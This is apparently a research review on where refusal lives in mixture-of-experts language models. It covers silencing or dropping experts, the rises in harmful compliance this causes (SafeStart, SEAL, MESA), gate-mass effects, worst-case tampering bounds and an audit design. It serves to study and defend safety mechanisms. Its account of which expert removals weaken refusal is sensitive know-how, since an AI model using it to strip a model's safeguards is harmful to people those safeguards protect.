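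On one set of disguised harmful requests, this method raised DeepSeek-V2-Lite's safety score from 43.4% to 90.9%. The model's score on school mathematics rose from 56% to 66%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model reduced it to 16%. Training only the router raised the safety score to 60.2%, which supports the suspicion that some improvement can come from routing around the silenced experts.

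Sun and colleagues tested the trained models by removing parts of them, repeating the random and targeted masking they had used on the original models. They did not retrain the models afterwards. In conference slides, they describe MESA as consistently more resistant to masking than both the original model and a model trained with the method from *SAFEx*, but in their paper they claim this only for most cases. The advantage was clearest in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

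The MESA models started with higher scores, so a higher score after masking doesn't by itself show redundancy. The drop from each model's starting score would be more informative. After MESA training, the experts most active on harmful requests also overlapped less with the original safety experts. Safety may have spread over more experts or moved to different ones, and masking the experts that were most active before training would make the model look robust in either case. A stricter test would rank the experts again after training and mask the most active ones.

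### Placing safety in the shared experts

*SEAL* needs no substitute because it trains the shared experts, which always run. The researchers trained adapters on about 41,000 pairs of answers, one safe and one unsafe, and left the router and the routed experts unchanged. The adapters amounted to between 0.06% and 0.25% of each model's parameters.

They then damaged the models by zeroing selected neurons within the shared or routed experts. The table gives the percentage of plainly worded harmful requests that each model complied with. Each cell gives the original model's figure first, then the figure for the model trained with SEAL. For the damaged models, each figure is the highest from four variants of the damage.

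| Model | No damage | Shared experts damaged | Routed experts damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5 → 15.6 | 32.4 → 19.7 | 39.4 → 14.8 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3 → 8.5 | 60.3 → 21.1 | 74.2 → 13.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7 → 2.4 | 14.3 → 2.9 | 48.0 → 25.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8 → 1.1 | 5.7 → 1.1 | 5.9 → 13.2 |

In DeepSeekMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE, the shared experts helped protect against damage to the routed experts. This damage raised harmful compliance by about 12 or 13 points in the original models, but by 5 points in the trained DeepSeekMoE and not at all in the trained Qwen1.5-MoE. GLM gained much less protection. Its trained version complied less often than the original both with and without the damage, but the damage still raised harmful compliance by 23 points, compared with 27 in the original.

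Training made Qwen3.5 more fragile, so adding a safeguard can evidently weaken an existing one. Damage to the model's routed experts had almost no effect before training but raised harmful compliance by 12 points afterwards. Its shared expert is only about a tenth as wide as that of Qwen1.5-MoE, and the researchers suggest that training it changed the routing or activity that the routed experts' safety depended on. With disguised requests, the trained GLM also did slightly worse than the original after damage to the routed experts (62.1% against 58.2%).

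After training, DeepSeekMoE also relied more on its shared experts, a small part of the model, for safety. Second lesions reveal a similar new dependence in monkeys. Damaging the shared experts made almost no difference before training, but afterwards it raised harmful compliance from 8.5% to 21.1%, although the model had become safer overall. This damage zeroed only selected neurons, which leaves much of a shared expert working. Losing a whole one would be far more serious, since Dai and colleagues found that removing shared experts badly impaired a small model's ability to predict text.

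Training both kinds of expert may reduce this reliance. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the researchers trained either the shared experts (a variant of SEAL), three routed experts, or both sets together. After damage to both kinds of expert, harmful compliance was 16.6% with only the shared experts trained, 25.9% with only the routed experts trained and 4.8% with both. The last figure needs some caution because it is lower than the same model's 8.2% before the damage. The judge counted unclear and off-topic answers as non-compliant, and damage may have produced more of them.

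## Refusal when serving systems run fewer experts

Companies that run MoE models for customers sometimes leave experts out for reasons unrelated to safety. A chip can fail, making the experts on it unavailable, or engineers can run fewer experts per token to make the model faster. If refusal also falls in these cases, a similar fall after masking experts chosen for their link to refusal is weaker evidence that those experts specialise in safety.

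### Experts lost to hardware failure

The largest MoE models need many chips, each holding some of the experts. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Huawei Cloud's software recovers when one chip fails. If other chips hold copies of the lost experts, the software uses those. Otherwise it can reload the experts from disk, or mask them and continue without them. Recovery without reloading takes about 10 seconds, compared with 83 for a full restart.

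To see how missing experts affect test scores, the researchers masked up to half of the experts in DeepSeek V3. They masked either the experts that the router selected most often on each test or experts at regular intervals. The table gives scores in percent.

| Share of experts masked | Average of ten scores, most used masked | Average of ten scores, regular intervals | School mathematics, most used masked | School mathematics, regular intervals |
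|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 68.3 | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| 1/32 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 63.5 |
| 1/8 | 66.3 | 66.8 | 54.0 | 58.9 |
| 1/4 | 62.5 | 64.1 | 31.8 | 53.4 |
| 1/2 | 54.2 | 63.1 | 11.1 | 52.3 |

With 1/32 of the experts missing, 16 times the share that *SAFEx* masked in Qwen3, the average score across ten tests fell by at most 0.4 points. But none of the tests measures refusal. Nine are multiple-choice, and the score on the only one with written answers, school mathematics, fell much faster as more experts went missing.

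Masking the most used experts was also a milder intervention than it sounds. Li and colleagues counted how often the router selected each expert number across all layers, then masked the highest-ranking numbers in every layer. Experts with the same number in different layers have no special connection, so this method could easily have missed an expert that matters a great deal in a single layer.

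Other designs avoid the problem by keeping copies of experts, which takes extra memory. In *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) restore every lost expert before the system answers any more requests, because otherwise it is "no longer executing the intended model". Their system fetches spare copies from memory when necessary, and it resumed 11 seconds after losing one chip. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026) describes inactive "shadow" experts on other chips. A copy has the same parameters as the expert it replaces, so the redundancy is exact, and refusal should stay the same apart from rounding errors.

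### Fewer experts for speed

Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts*, recommend running only about two thirds of the experts the router normally selects for each token. Across nine models, this preserved 98.8% of performance on average. Their eleven main tests cover knowledge, mathematics, programming and reasoning, but not refusal.

This method keeps every expert in the model but drops each token's lowest-ranked experts in every MoE layer, without replacing them. It therefore resembles zeroing, except that the zeroed experts differ from token to token.

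*SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested how running fewer experts affects refusal. Nine models received 472 harmful requests, both with all their usual experts and with about two thirds of them. Each request appeared once in plain form and twice inside published texts meant to make refusal less likely. The table shows the results for one of those texts, which discourages the model from refusing. The main judge was Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies answers as safe or harmful.

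| Model | Experts kept per token | Rescales weights to a fixed total | Harmful compliance, all experts | Change, main judge | Change, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 of 4 | no | 46.6% | +18.4 | +16.5 |
| OLMoE | 6 of 8 | no | 24.2% | +9.5 | +8.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4 of 6 | no | 43.6% | +6.6 | +5.3 |
| Qwen2-57B | 6 of 8 | no | 45.3% | +2.3 | +0.9 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 4 of 6 | no | 37.5% | −0.6 | −1.9 |
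| Ling-lite | 4 of 6 | yes | 41.7% | +0.8 | −4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 4 | yes | 6.6% | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 6 of 8 | yes | 10.0% | −4.2 | −2.5 |
| Moonlight | 4 of 6 | yes | 86.9% | −5.3 | −6.4 |

The main judge's scores showed a statistically significant rise in harmful compliance in the first three models and a significant fall in the last two. The change depended heavily on how the request was worded. On plain requests, harmful compliance rose by 3.4 points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and fell by 4.9 in Moonlight, and no other model changed by more than a point.

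Accuracy tests gave almost no sign that refusal had weakened. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by at most 1.8 points in the eight models whose accuracy the researchers measured. A loss of accuracy also does not necessarily weaken refusal. A version of Qwen1.5-MoE with less precisely stored parameters lost more accuracy than the version running fewer experts, but its harmful compliance rate fell by 8.5 points.

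Refusal can therefore fall while ordinary abilities survive, even if nobody selected the missing experts for a role in refusal.

The largest rise remained when people labeled the responses, but it was smaller. Two annotators labeled 587 responses from two of the models without knowing which version had produced them, and agreed on 97.3%. When only clearly harmful answers were counted, harmful compliance rose by 13.6 points in Qwen1.5-MoE, rather than 18.4, and by 2.5 points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which could be due to chance (p = 0.088). When answers that went along with the request but gave little usable content were also counted, the rises were 17.0 and 4.7 points.

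Most of the gap comes from those partial answers. In Qwen1.5-MoE, dropping experts raised the share of partial answers from 17.6% to 22.3% by one annotator's count, and Llama Guard labeled nearly all of them harmful. Llama Guard's errors therefore didn't cancel out between the two versions of the model.

Garbled text caused a worse measurement error when Qwen3 ran only two of its eight experts. The main judge recorded a 24.8-point rise in harmful answers, but nearly half of the answers it newly labelled harmful were mostly repetition, and the second judge recorded a 4.7-point fall. The model's score on school mathematics dropped from 93% to 3%.

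### Telling a change from noise

Each model answered the same requests with and without the dropped experts, so each request has two labels. A forward flip is a request whose answer changed from safe to harmful when the experts were dropped, and a reverse flip is one whose answer changed from harmful to safe. Qwen1.5-MoE had 101 forward flips and 14 reverse flips, for a net change of (101 − 14)/472, or 18.4 percentage points. The other 357 requests kept their labels, so they don't show the direction of the change.

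The exact McNemar test treats each flip as the toss of a fair coin and gives the probability of an imbalance at least as large as the one observed. With b forward flips, c reverse flips and m the smaller of the two,

p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, j) / 2^(b + c), summed over j from 0 to m (with a maximum of 1).

C(b + c, j) is the number of ways to choose j flips out of b + c. For 101 and 14 flips, p is about 2 × 10^−17. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite's 63 and 32 flips, p is 0.002. An unpaired test would compare the totals, 206 harmful answers before and 237 after, as if they came from unrelated requests. It would give a p of about 0.04. Potraghloo and colleagues corrected for their 21 main tests. The p of 0.002 remained significant after the correction, but 0.04 would not have.

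The test alone can't show that the missing experts caused the flips, because an unchanged model also flips. The researchers avoided deliberate randomness by always taking the most probable next token. But a chip can add numbers in a different order depending on which requests it processes together, and the resulting rounding differences can decide a close choice between two tokens.

To measure this noise, the researchers reran seven unmodified models four times each with the requests in a different order, which gave 84 comparisons across the three wordings. Up to 12.5% of requests changed label, but the changes nearly cancelled out, so the net change never exceeded 2.75 points. Four comparisons had a p-value below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce. This noise is far too small to explain the 20-point falls in *SAFEx*. Noise is a more serious concern for Siddiky's test of Mixtral,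 in which two unmodified runs differed by ten refusals in a hundred.

Using a single run of the original model as the baseline can mislead. In DeepSeek-MoE-16B, all four reruns had lower harmful compliance than the first run, by between 1.5 and 3.6 points. Keeping four of six experts seemed to lower the rate by 0.6 points compared with the first run, but raised it by 1.2 points compared with the average of all five runs. The choice of baseline changes the larger rises little. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the rise was between 17.4 and 19.1 points whichever of the five runs was used.

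A net change of zero can also hide real changes. On plain requests, Qwen1.5-MoE had 14 flips in each direction after it lost a quarter of its selected experts, while a rerun of the intact model produced 9 flips in total.

### Lost gate mass and lost experts

The three models that became significantly more compliant all use the router's weights without rescaling them. Dropping an expert from such a model also lowers the gate mass, so the routed experts together contribute less to the layer's output. The other two models that don't rescale, Qwen2-57B and DeepSeek-MoE-16B, also became significantly more compliant when they lost more experts. Of the four models that do rescale, only Qwen3 became significantly more compliant with this wording, and that was in the test that produced so much repetition.

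Potraghloo and colleagues used three controls to separate the effect of losing gate mass from the effect of losing experts. Suppose a router gives its four selected experts weights of 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, which sum to a gate mass of 0.75. Dropping the last expert lowers the mass to 0.65. The first control keeps all four experts but multiplies their weights by 0.65/0.75, which lowers the mass to the same 0.65. The second drops the last expert and multiplies the other three weights by 0.75/0.65, which restores the mass to 0.75. The third replaces the last expert with the fifth-ranked one at the same weight, so neither the number of experts nor the mass changes.

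| Change in harmful compliance (points) | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer experts, lower mass | +18.4 | +6.6 | +9.5 |
| All experts, lower mass | +4.0 | +8.1 | +4.2 |
| Fewer experts, mass restored | +12.3 | −2.1 | +0.6 |
| Last expert swapped for the next-ranked one | +11.9 | +6.1 | +5.3 |

Lowering the mass alone weakened refusal in all three models, even though every selected expert still ran. This resembles diaschisis in the brain, because the later layers are undamaged but receive a weaker signal from the experts than they did in training.

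In DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE, restoring the mass removed the rise even without the missing experts. Those experts therefore look permissive, because refusal depended more on the usual strength of the combined signal than on anything particular they supplied. The finches' simulated song circuit recovered similarly once its neurons had adjusted to the missing input. A model can't make that adjustment by itself, but an engineer can make it by rescaling the weights.

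In Qwen1.5-MoE, by contrast, restoring the mass removed only a third of the rise. Its lowest-ranked experts may contribute something the others don't. But restoring the mass also gives the remaining experts more weight than usual, which could itself do some harm. In OLMoE, losing both mass and experts raised harmful compliance by 9.5 points, about twice the sum of the two separate effects, so neither loss alone explains the result.

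The last row of the table is the most relevant to substitution, because the swap resembles masking the lowest-ranked selected expert. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE, bringing in the next-ranked expert weakened refusal more than leaving the slots empty and strengthening the remaining experts. A substitute can evidently worsen the loss of refusal, so the refusal rate after masking may understate how much refusal the remaining experts could support without the substitute. However, the swap is harsher than ordinary masking because it gives the replacement more weight than the router would have and affects every token in every MoE layer.

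A test within a single model, Ling-lite, also supports the role of gate mass. With the model's usual rescaling of weights, keeping four of six experts raised harmful compliance by only 0.8 points. When the researchers turned rescaling off, it rose by 5.7 points.

### Why the start of a response matters most

A model processes the whole prompt before answering, and its computation at the last prompt token produces the first token (a word or word fragment) of the answer. In Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 of the 101 answers that turned harmful already differed from the original at that first token. Pairs of answers that kept the same label diverged after a median of 10 tokens.

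That pattern could arise because answers that diverge early have more text left in which to differ. The researchers therefore dropped experts only while the model processed the prompt and produced the first token, then let the full model finish the answer. This reproduced 91% of the rise in Qwen1.5-MoE, 62% in OLMoE and about half in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, though the DeepSeek result could be due to chance. When they instead ran all experts at the start and fewer afterwards, the rise was at most 0.9 points in all three models.

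In OLMoE, running fewer experts after the first token therefore did harm only if the model had also run fewer at the start. This is probably because a response that opens with a refusal tends to continue as one, much as early digits led to more digits in the experiment by Athmaram and colleagues.

The number of experts run on the prompt matters, as well as the number run on the first token of the answer. When OLMoE ran fewer experts on the earlier prompt tokens but all of them on the last prompt token and the first words of the answer, nearly the whole rise remained. In Qwen1.5-MoE, about 40% of it remained. Attention can carry a weakened representation of the request into the answer even after all the experts are running again.

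Results from other ways of running fewer experts are consistent with the same explanation. One rule skips experts whose weight is far below the top expert's, and another keeps experts until their combined weight reaches a threshold. The researchers set both to run roughly as many experts on generated tokens as the fixed rule does, but the rules run different numbers at the last prompt token. Each cell below gives the average number of experts run at that token, then the change in harmful compliance in points.

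| Rule | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip experts with relatively low weight | 3.4; −1.9 | 4.1; +1.3 | 7.2; +1.9 |
| Keep a fixed number | 3.0; +18.4 | 4.0; +6.6 | 6.0; +9.5 |
| Keep experts up to a total weight | 2.4; +30.1 | 3.2; +11.2 | 6.1; +8.9 |

In each model, refusal weakened least under the rule that ran the most experts at the last prompt token and most under the rule that ran the fewest. This is only supporting evidence, because the rules also differ in other ways and the third reduces accuracy more.

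The researchers also looked at the model's internal state at the last prompt token. The average difference between its states for harmful and harmless requests gives a direction that seems to represent whether to refuse. Dropping experts moved the state towards the harmless side. When the researchers moved it back along this direction, the rise due to the first token fell from 15.5 points to 0.4 in Qwen1.5-MoE and from 5.1 to 1.5 in OLMoE. Restoring the state along random directions didn't help.

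Nearly every refusal moved towards the harmless side. Those that turned into harmful answers had moved no further than the rest, but the intact model had been less confident in their first token. In Qwen1.5-MoE, 70% of the least confident third of refusals turned into harmful answers, compared with 13% of the most confident third. The measured loss therefore depends on how many refusals were already marginal in the intact model, as well as on how much the removal weakens them.

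### All experts at the start

*SafeStart* bases its remedy on this timing, running all the usual experts on the prompt and the first eight generated tokens, and the smaller number after that. On the 472 requests, the remaining changes were −0.6 points in Qwen1.5-MoE, +0.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and +1.3 in OLMoE, all within the range of rerun noise.

Potraghloo and colleagues had chosen eight tokens partly from results on those same requests, so they repeated the test on 889 new requests, using an analysis they had fixed in advance.

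| Change on new requests (points) | Fewer experts throughout | All experts at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | +21.4 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +5.8 | +2.6 |
| OLMoE | +10.3 | +0.8 |

They had decided beforehand to call the remedy successful if they could rule out a rise of 3 points or more. It met this standard in Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE but not in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where it removed only 56% of the rise. With the remedy, the system kept at least 85% of the gain in writing speed when it handled 8 or 32 requests at a time. At 128 requests, running fewer experts barely speeds up most of the models, so an operator would weaken refusal for little benefit.

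The first token is not always decisive. When DeepSeek-MoE-16B ran with half its experts, its harmful compliance rose by 13.8 points, but dropping experts only up to the first token lowered it. A version of the remedy that took the first eight tokens from the full model still removed the rise, so the change probably happened slightly after the first token. The remedy also works less well when the prompt determines how the answer begins. With such prompts, Ling-lite's harmful compliance rose by 12.5 points with the remedy and 6.8 points without it.

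A system that has lost a chip can't apply this remedy unless it has copies of the missing experts. Its operator could still measure whether refusal has changed. For the small models in *SafeStart*, generating and judging 1,416 answers took minutes on a single graphics chip. The same test on DeepSeek V3 with 1/32 of its experts masked would need far more hardware, but little more effort than Li and colleagues put into collecting their ten accuracy scores.

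## Formal models of redundancy and the measurement of refusal

An operator who counts refusals after a chip fails can tell how much refusal survived, but not how much a second failure would remove. That depends on whether the two lost groups of experts did different jobs or could each do the same one. Neuroscientists have worked on this problem for decades, and some of their methods also apply to mixture-of-experts models.

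### Lesions that can reveal degeneracy

Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001) that degeneracy occurs at every level of biology. In the genetic code, for example, several triplets of DNA letters specify the same amino acid. They held that natural selection both needs degeneracy and inevitably produces it.

In *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, Price and Friston (2002) pointed out that if two brain systems can each support a task, a patient who loses one of them may still perform normally, so a study of that patient misses both. Scans of healthy people don't help if both systems are active at once, because they can't show that either would be enough alone. Price and Friston therefore proposed alternating between studies of patients and scans of healthy people.

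Friston and Price (2011), in *Modules and brain mapping*, later expressed the two possibilities as formulas. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that a patient has damage in area 1 and in area 2, and suppose that the two kinds of damage occur independently. Then

if the task needs both areas: probability of a deficit = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

if either area is enough: probability of a deficit = p₁p₂.

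If each area is damaged in 30% of patients, the first rule predicts a deficit in 51% of them and the second predicts one in 9%.

To tell the rules apart, researchers need patients with damage to one area, to the other and to both. In an example from Friston and Price, two patients who each had damage to only one of two suspected pathways read aloud normally, while a third with damage to both did not. The third patient had also lost more brain tissue, so Lashley's mass action would predict much the same result. Scans of healthy readers give the two-pathway account some independent support, because people with more activity in one pathway tended to have less in the other.

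*Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* points out that researchers can't separate the functions of brain regions that are always damaged together. Strokes seldom produce the combinations of damage needed to tell such regions apart. Experimenters on MoE models don't have this problem, since they can silence any combination of experts.

Sajid, Parr and colleagues define degeneracy as the entropy of a system's beliefs about what caused an outcome. If an observer knows only that a person lifted a cup, and thinks either hand equally likely, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. If the observer knows that the person always uses the right hand, the entropy is zero. The same entropy computed from a router's probabilities would measure only how evenly the router spreads its tokens, and two experts can share tokens equally even if neither can support refusal alone.

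### Simulations of recovery

Researchers can build redundancy into a simulation and see what kind of recovery follows. Sajid, Holmes and colleagues simulated a person who hears one of five words, tries to repeat it and finds out whether the attempt was right. The simulated person has two systems for the task and begins with a strong expectation of using the more precise one.

| Damage | Correct answers over 1,000 trials |
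|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Preferred system disconnected | 54% |
| Preferred system disconnected, alternative also impaired | 29% |
| Both systems partly disconnected | about 43% |

With the preferred system disconnected, performance dropped sharply in the first 50 trials and then partly recovered. The researchers held the connections constant in this version, so the recovery involved no relearning. After enough wrong answers, the simulated person inferred that the preferred system no longer worked and switched to the other. A router receives no such feedback, so it keeps selecting an expert whose output an experimenter has zeroed. Masking the expert forces the router to select another.

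Partial damage to both systems led to no recovery, because the simulated person couldn't work out which system to rely on. The paper emphasises that this was worse in the long run than losing one system completely. However, the "partial" damage was severe, reducing the precision of both systems to 0.1, from 1.0 in the preferred system and 0.9 in the alternative. Milder damage to both might well have been less harmful in the long run than losing one completely.

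Weakening an expert can nevertheless do more harm than removing it, because a weakened expert keeps its slot and the router doesn't run a replacement. In the earlier top-2 example, masking expert S before the softmax left a push of 2.83 towards refusal. Halving S's output instead would leave 0.40 × 5 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.50.

In *A unified neurocomputational bilateral model of spoken language production in healthy participants*, Chang and Lambon Ralph (2020) wanted to explain why left-sided strokes cause so many lasting language problems when healthy people use both sides of the brain for language. In the patient data they cite, 151 of 307 people with left-sided strokes had difficulty repeating words, compared with 5 of 93 with right-sided strokes. Their model is a neural network that learns to repeat words through two parallel pathways. The pathways are built to differ only in size, with 60 units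 per layer on the left and 30 on the right.

The researchers deleted half of the units in one layer on one side, added noise to that layer's connections, and trained the network on another 100,000 word presentations. Performance collapsed and only partly recovered after damage on the left, but dipped slightly and soon returned to normal after damage on the right. A difference in capacity is therefore enough to reproduce the main pattern in patients, without a dormant language system on the right or any inhibition between the two sides. However, the model may underestimate the mild problems that some people have after right-sided strokes.

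Activity in the network could also be misleading. After moderate damage on the left, the right pathway's activity rose quickly while accuracy hardly changed. Most of the improvement came long after that activity had levelled off. The similarity of the network's internal patterns for words that should sound alike was a much better guide to accuracy. By analogy, a jump in the number of tokens sent to an expert after masking would be weak evidence that the expert now supports refusal.

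In *Structural-and-dynamical similarity predicts compensatory brain areas*, Chakraborty, Saha and colleagues (2023) tried to predict which brain areas compensate for a lesion. They used scans of 49 healthy people to simulate 68 brain regions, removed one region, and let the others adjust their inhibition until their firing rates returned to normal. Their results suggest that the areas most involved in this adjustment tend to be near the missing region or to have connections similar to its own.

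The simulated brains had no task to perform, so the model shows that balanced activity returned but not that any ability did. Similarity was also a poor predictor of replacements in the MoE models that Ali and colleagues pruned.

### Single and joint losses

Two invented cases show how much researchers can miss by silencing experts only one at a time. In each, a model refuses 95% of harmful requests when experts A and B both work and 20% when neither does.

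| | Either expert is nearly enough | Both experts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with both working | 95% | 95% |
| Refusal with only one working | 90% | 25% |
| Refusal with neither working | 20% | 20% |
| Loss from silencing one expert | 5 points | 70 points |
| Loss from silencing both | 75 points | 75 points |
| Joint loss minus the two single losses | +65 points | −65 points |

Silencing only A would make refusal look robust in the first model and fragile in the second, while silencing both experts together would show no difference between the models. An experimenter needs all four refusal rates (with both experts working, only A working, only B working, and neither working) to see that the experts can replace each other in the first model and depend on each other in the second.

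Real results will be harder to interpret, because a joint loss can exceed the sum of the single losses even if neither expert replaces the other. Suppose that the margins by which a model refuses different requests are normally distributed, and that each of two experts adds 1.2 standard deviations to every margin, whether or not the other is working. If the intact model refuses 95% of requests, silencing one expert lowers refusal to 67% and silencing both lowers it to 22.5%. The single losses are 28 points each, which sum to 56, but the joint loss is about 72. It is larger because the first removal mostly uses up spare margin, leaving many requests close to the point where refusal fails.

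In the first invented case, under the same bell curve, two single losses of 5 points would produce a joint loss of about 13, far below 75. An excess that large would be hard to explain by the shape of the curve, though it could occur if most requests had nearly the same margin. Measuring the margins directly would show whether they do.

### Sharing out the credit

*Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which summarises the results of testing many combinations of lesions. The method uses a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert's Shapley value is the average rise in refusal when that expert is added, taken over every possible order of adding the experts one at a time.

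With two experts there are only two orders. Let x be the refusal rate with just one expert working. If A joins first, refusal rises from 20 to x. If A joins second, it rises from x to 95. A's Shapley value is therefore

[(x − 20) + (95 − x)] / 2 = 37.5 points.

The x cancels, so A and B each get 37.5 points in both invented cases, even though x is 90 in the first and 25 in the second. The rule guarantees this because the values must add up to the 75-point difference between the complete model and the one with neither expert, and interchangeable experts must get equal shares. An engineer who had only the two values could add them to find the joint loss, but couldn't tell whether the failure of one expert would cause a loss of 5 points or 70.

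With three experts, Shapley values no longer determine even the joint effect of silencing two of them. Suppose that refusal is again 95% with all the experts working and 20% with none. In one model, any single expert is enough to keep refusal at 95%. In another, refusal falls to 20% as soon as any expert is missing. Each expert has a Shapley value of 25 points in both models, so the values for A and B add up to 50. But silencing A and B leaves refusal unchanged in the first model and lowers it by 75 points in the second.

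Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, show that the method can find effects that single lesions miss. They evolved a tiny network to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It played modestly well, averaging 337 points against 148 for random play. They then removed its neurons and connections one at a time. Removing one neuron's connection to itself did the most damage, but removing that whole neuron, along with all 11 of its connections, did no harm.

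The neuron produced the choice "no action", and the looping connection inhibited it. Without the loop, another input overexcited the neuron and the player stopped moving. Removing that input as well restored normal play, much as a second lesion restored vision in Sprague's cats. The network's parameters never changed, so this kind of recovery requires no learning and could in principle happen among experts.

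Shapley analysis ranked the "no action" neuron as the most influential, although it had seemed unimportant when lesioned alone. Fakhar and Hilgetag consider the Shapley ranking more accurate, and they have a good case if the aim is to understand how the network works. But a single lesion is enough to find out how well the network plays without that neuron. Fakhar and Hilgetag also accept that averaging hides interactions between parts, and they used a separate pairwise measure to look for them. The number of paradoxical pairs they found depended on a cut-off that they describe as arbitrary.

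Shapley analysis of a large model takes a lot of computation. Researchers normally sample only some of the possible orders. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* reports that 1,000 sampled orders gave practically the same values as 10,000 in its brain simulations. Each order for Qwen3's 6,144 experts would require 6,144 refusal tests, so 1,000 orders would require about six million. In roughly half of those tests, the model would be missing most of its experts and might not produce readable sentences, let alone refusals.

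A smaller model would be more practical. Mixtral has 256 experts, so 1,000 orders would take 256,000 tests. The method can also measure more than a single score for a model's behaviour. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) used it to map how much each unit of a network contributes across a large output, such as thousands of pixels or tokens. An experimenter could use such a map to see whether an expert affects the first words of a reply more than the rest.

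### The worst-case loss

Someone worried about deliberate tampering needs to know the most damaging removal, which an average can't reveal. For a budget of b experts, define

W(b) = R(∅) − the lowest R(A) over all sets A of at most b experts,

where R(A) is again the refusal rate with set A silenced. Counting sets of "at most" b experts, instead of exactly b as before, matters because silencing an extra expert sometimes restores refusal. Under this definition, a larger budget can never give a smaller worst-case loss. If A and B are the only experts that affect refusal, W(1) is 5 points in the first invented case and 70 in the second, while W(2) is 75 in both.

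The harm from any set an experimenter tests is a lower bound on W(b), since the worst set must do at least that much. More searching can raise the bound, but it can't show that no worse set exists. A search that looks only at experts with large single losses would miss A and B in the first case. Testing every pair in Qwen3 would avoid that mistake, but at one minute per test, the 18.9 million pairs would take 36 years on one machine, and sets of three or more would remain unchecked.

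Random sampling instead estimates how common damaging sets are. If silencing each of 300 randomly chosen sets of twelve experts causes a loss of less than 5 points, the experimenter can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such sets would cause a larger loss. But Qwen3 has about 6 × 10^36 sets of twelve, and 1% of that is still 6 × 10^34 sets. The result would reassure an operator worried about random failures much more than one worried about sabotage.

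The search can also overstate the loss. If an experimenter tries a thousand sets and keeps the one with the lowest refusal rate, part of that low rate will usually be luck. The experimenter should test that set again on requests not used to choose it, and use only the second result, with its margin of error, as the lower bound.

An upper bound would need an argument that also covers the untested sets. Exact spare copies of every expert provide such an argument for the loss of any single expert, but substitution by different experts does not.

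### Why an audit has to remove experts

Researchers could save a great deal of computing if they could infer an expert's importance from how the router uses it. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether this works in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. At 200 positions in encyclopedia text, they ranked the experts working on a token by a general statistic, such as how often the router selects each one. They then compared how much next-token prediction worsened when they zeroed the top-ranked expert and when they zeroed the bottom-ranked one instead.

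They repeated this for four statistics at five layers of each model. Removing the top-ranked expert did not do reliably more harm in any of the 60 combinations. When they ranked experts by the weight that the router gave them for that particular token, they found an effect only in the last layer of OLMoE. The method can therefore detect moderate effects, but it could have missed small ones. The result means that frequent use alone is poor evidence that a model's behaviour depends on an expert. It doesn't contradict *SAFEx*, which measured refusal after removing experts throughout whole responses.

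Engmann and colleagues also zeroed up to seven of the eight experts active for a token in one layer of OLMoE. In the early and middle layers they tested, removing seven experts raised the average prediction error by less than 0.083 nats, which is like multiplying the probability of the right token by more than 0.92. In the last layer, it raised the error by 0.431 nats, which is like multiplying that probability by 0.65. Removing almost any expert would look harmless in the earlier layers, so a method's success at picking "unimportant" experts there is weak evidence that it can identify them.

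The damage in the last layer seems to conflict with *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking*, which found that late layers were the least sensitive. Part of the reason may be that masking an expert lets another run in its place, while zeroing doesn't. That replacement would make the loss matter little if late experts are largely interchangeable. The models and tests also differ, so confirming this would require comparing the two methods in the same model.

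### An audit of refusal

The experimenter should settle on the requests, the judge and the analysis before silencing any experts. Half of the requests serve to identify the suspected safety experts, and the other half to measure the effect of silencing them. The judge should record refusals, harmful answers and incoherent text separately. Rerunning the intact model several times shows how much its answers vary by chance. Comparing answers request by request, as in *SafeStart*, makes real changes easier to detect.

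The central comparison varies whether another expert replaces the silenced one and how much total weight the working experts have. Mass-matched masking masks an expert, then rescales the working experts' weights so that their total equals the gate mass the intact router would have given that token. The last condition matches the mass after zeroing instead. The earlier top-2 example gives these pushes towards refusal, compared with 4.50 in the intact layer.

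| | Weights left as they are | Gate mass matched to the intact layer |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing S | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| Masking S | 1.70 | 2.76 |

The replacement adds 1.20 at the original weights and 1.46 with the mass matched. Restoring the mass adds 0.80 without a replacement and 1.06 with one. Together, the two changes leave 1.74 of the loss unrecovered. In routers whose weights always add up to the same total, ordinary masking already keeps the mass constant, so the two entries in the bottom row would be equal.

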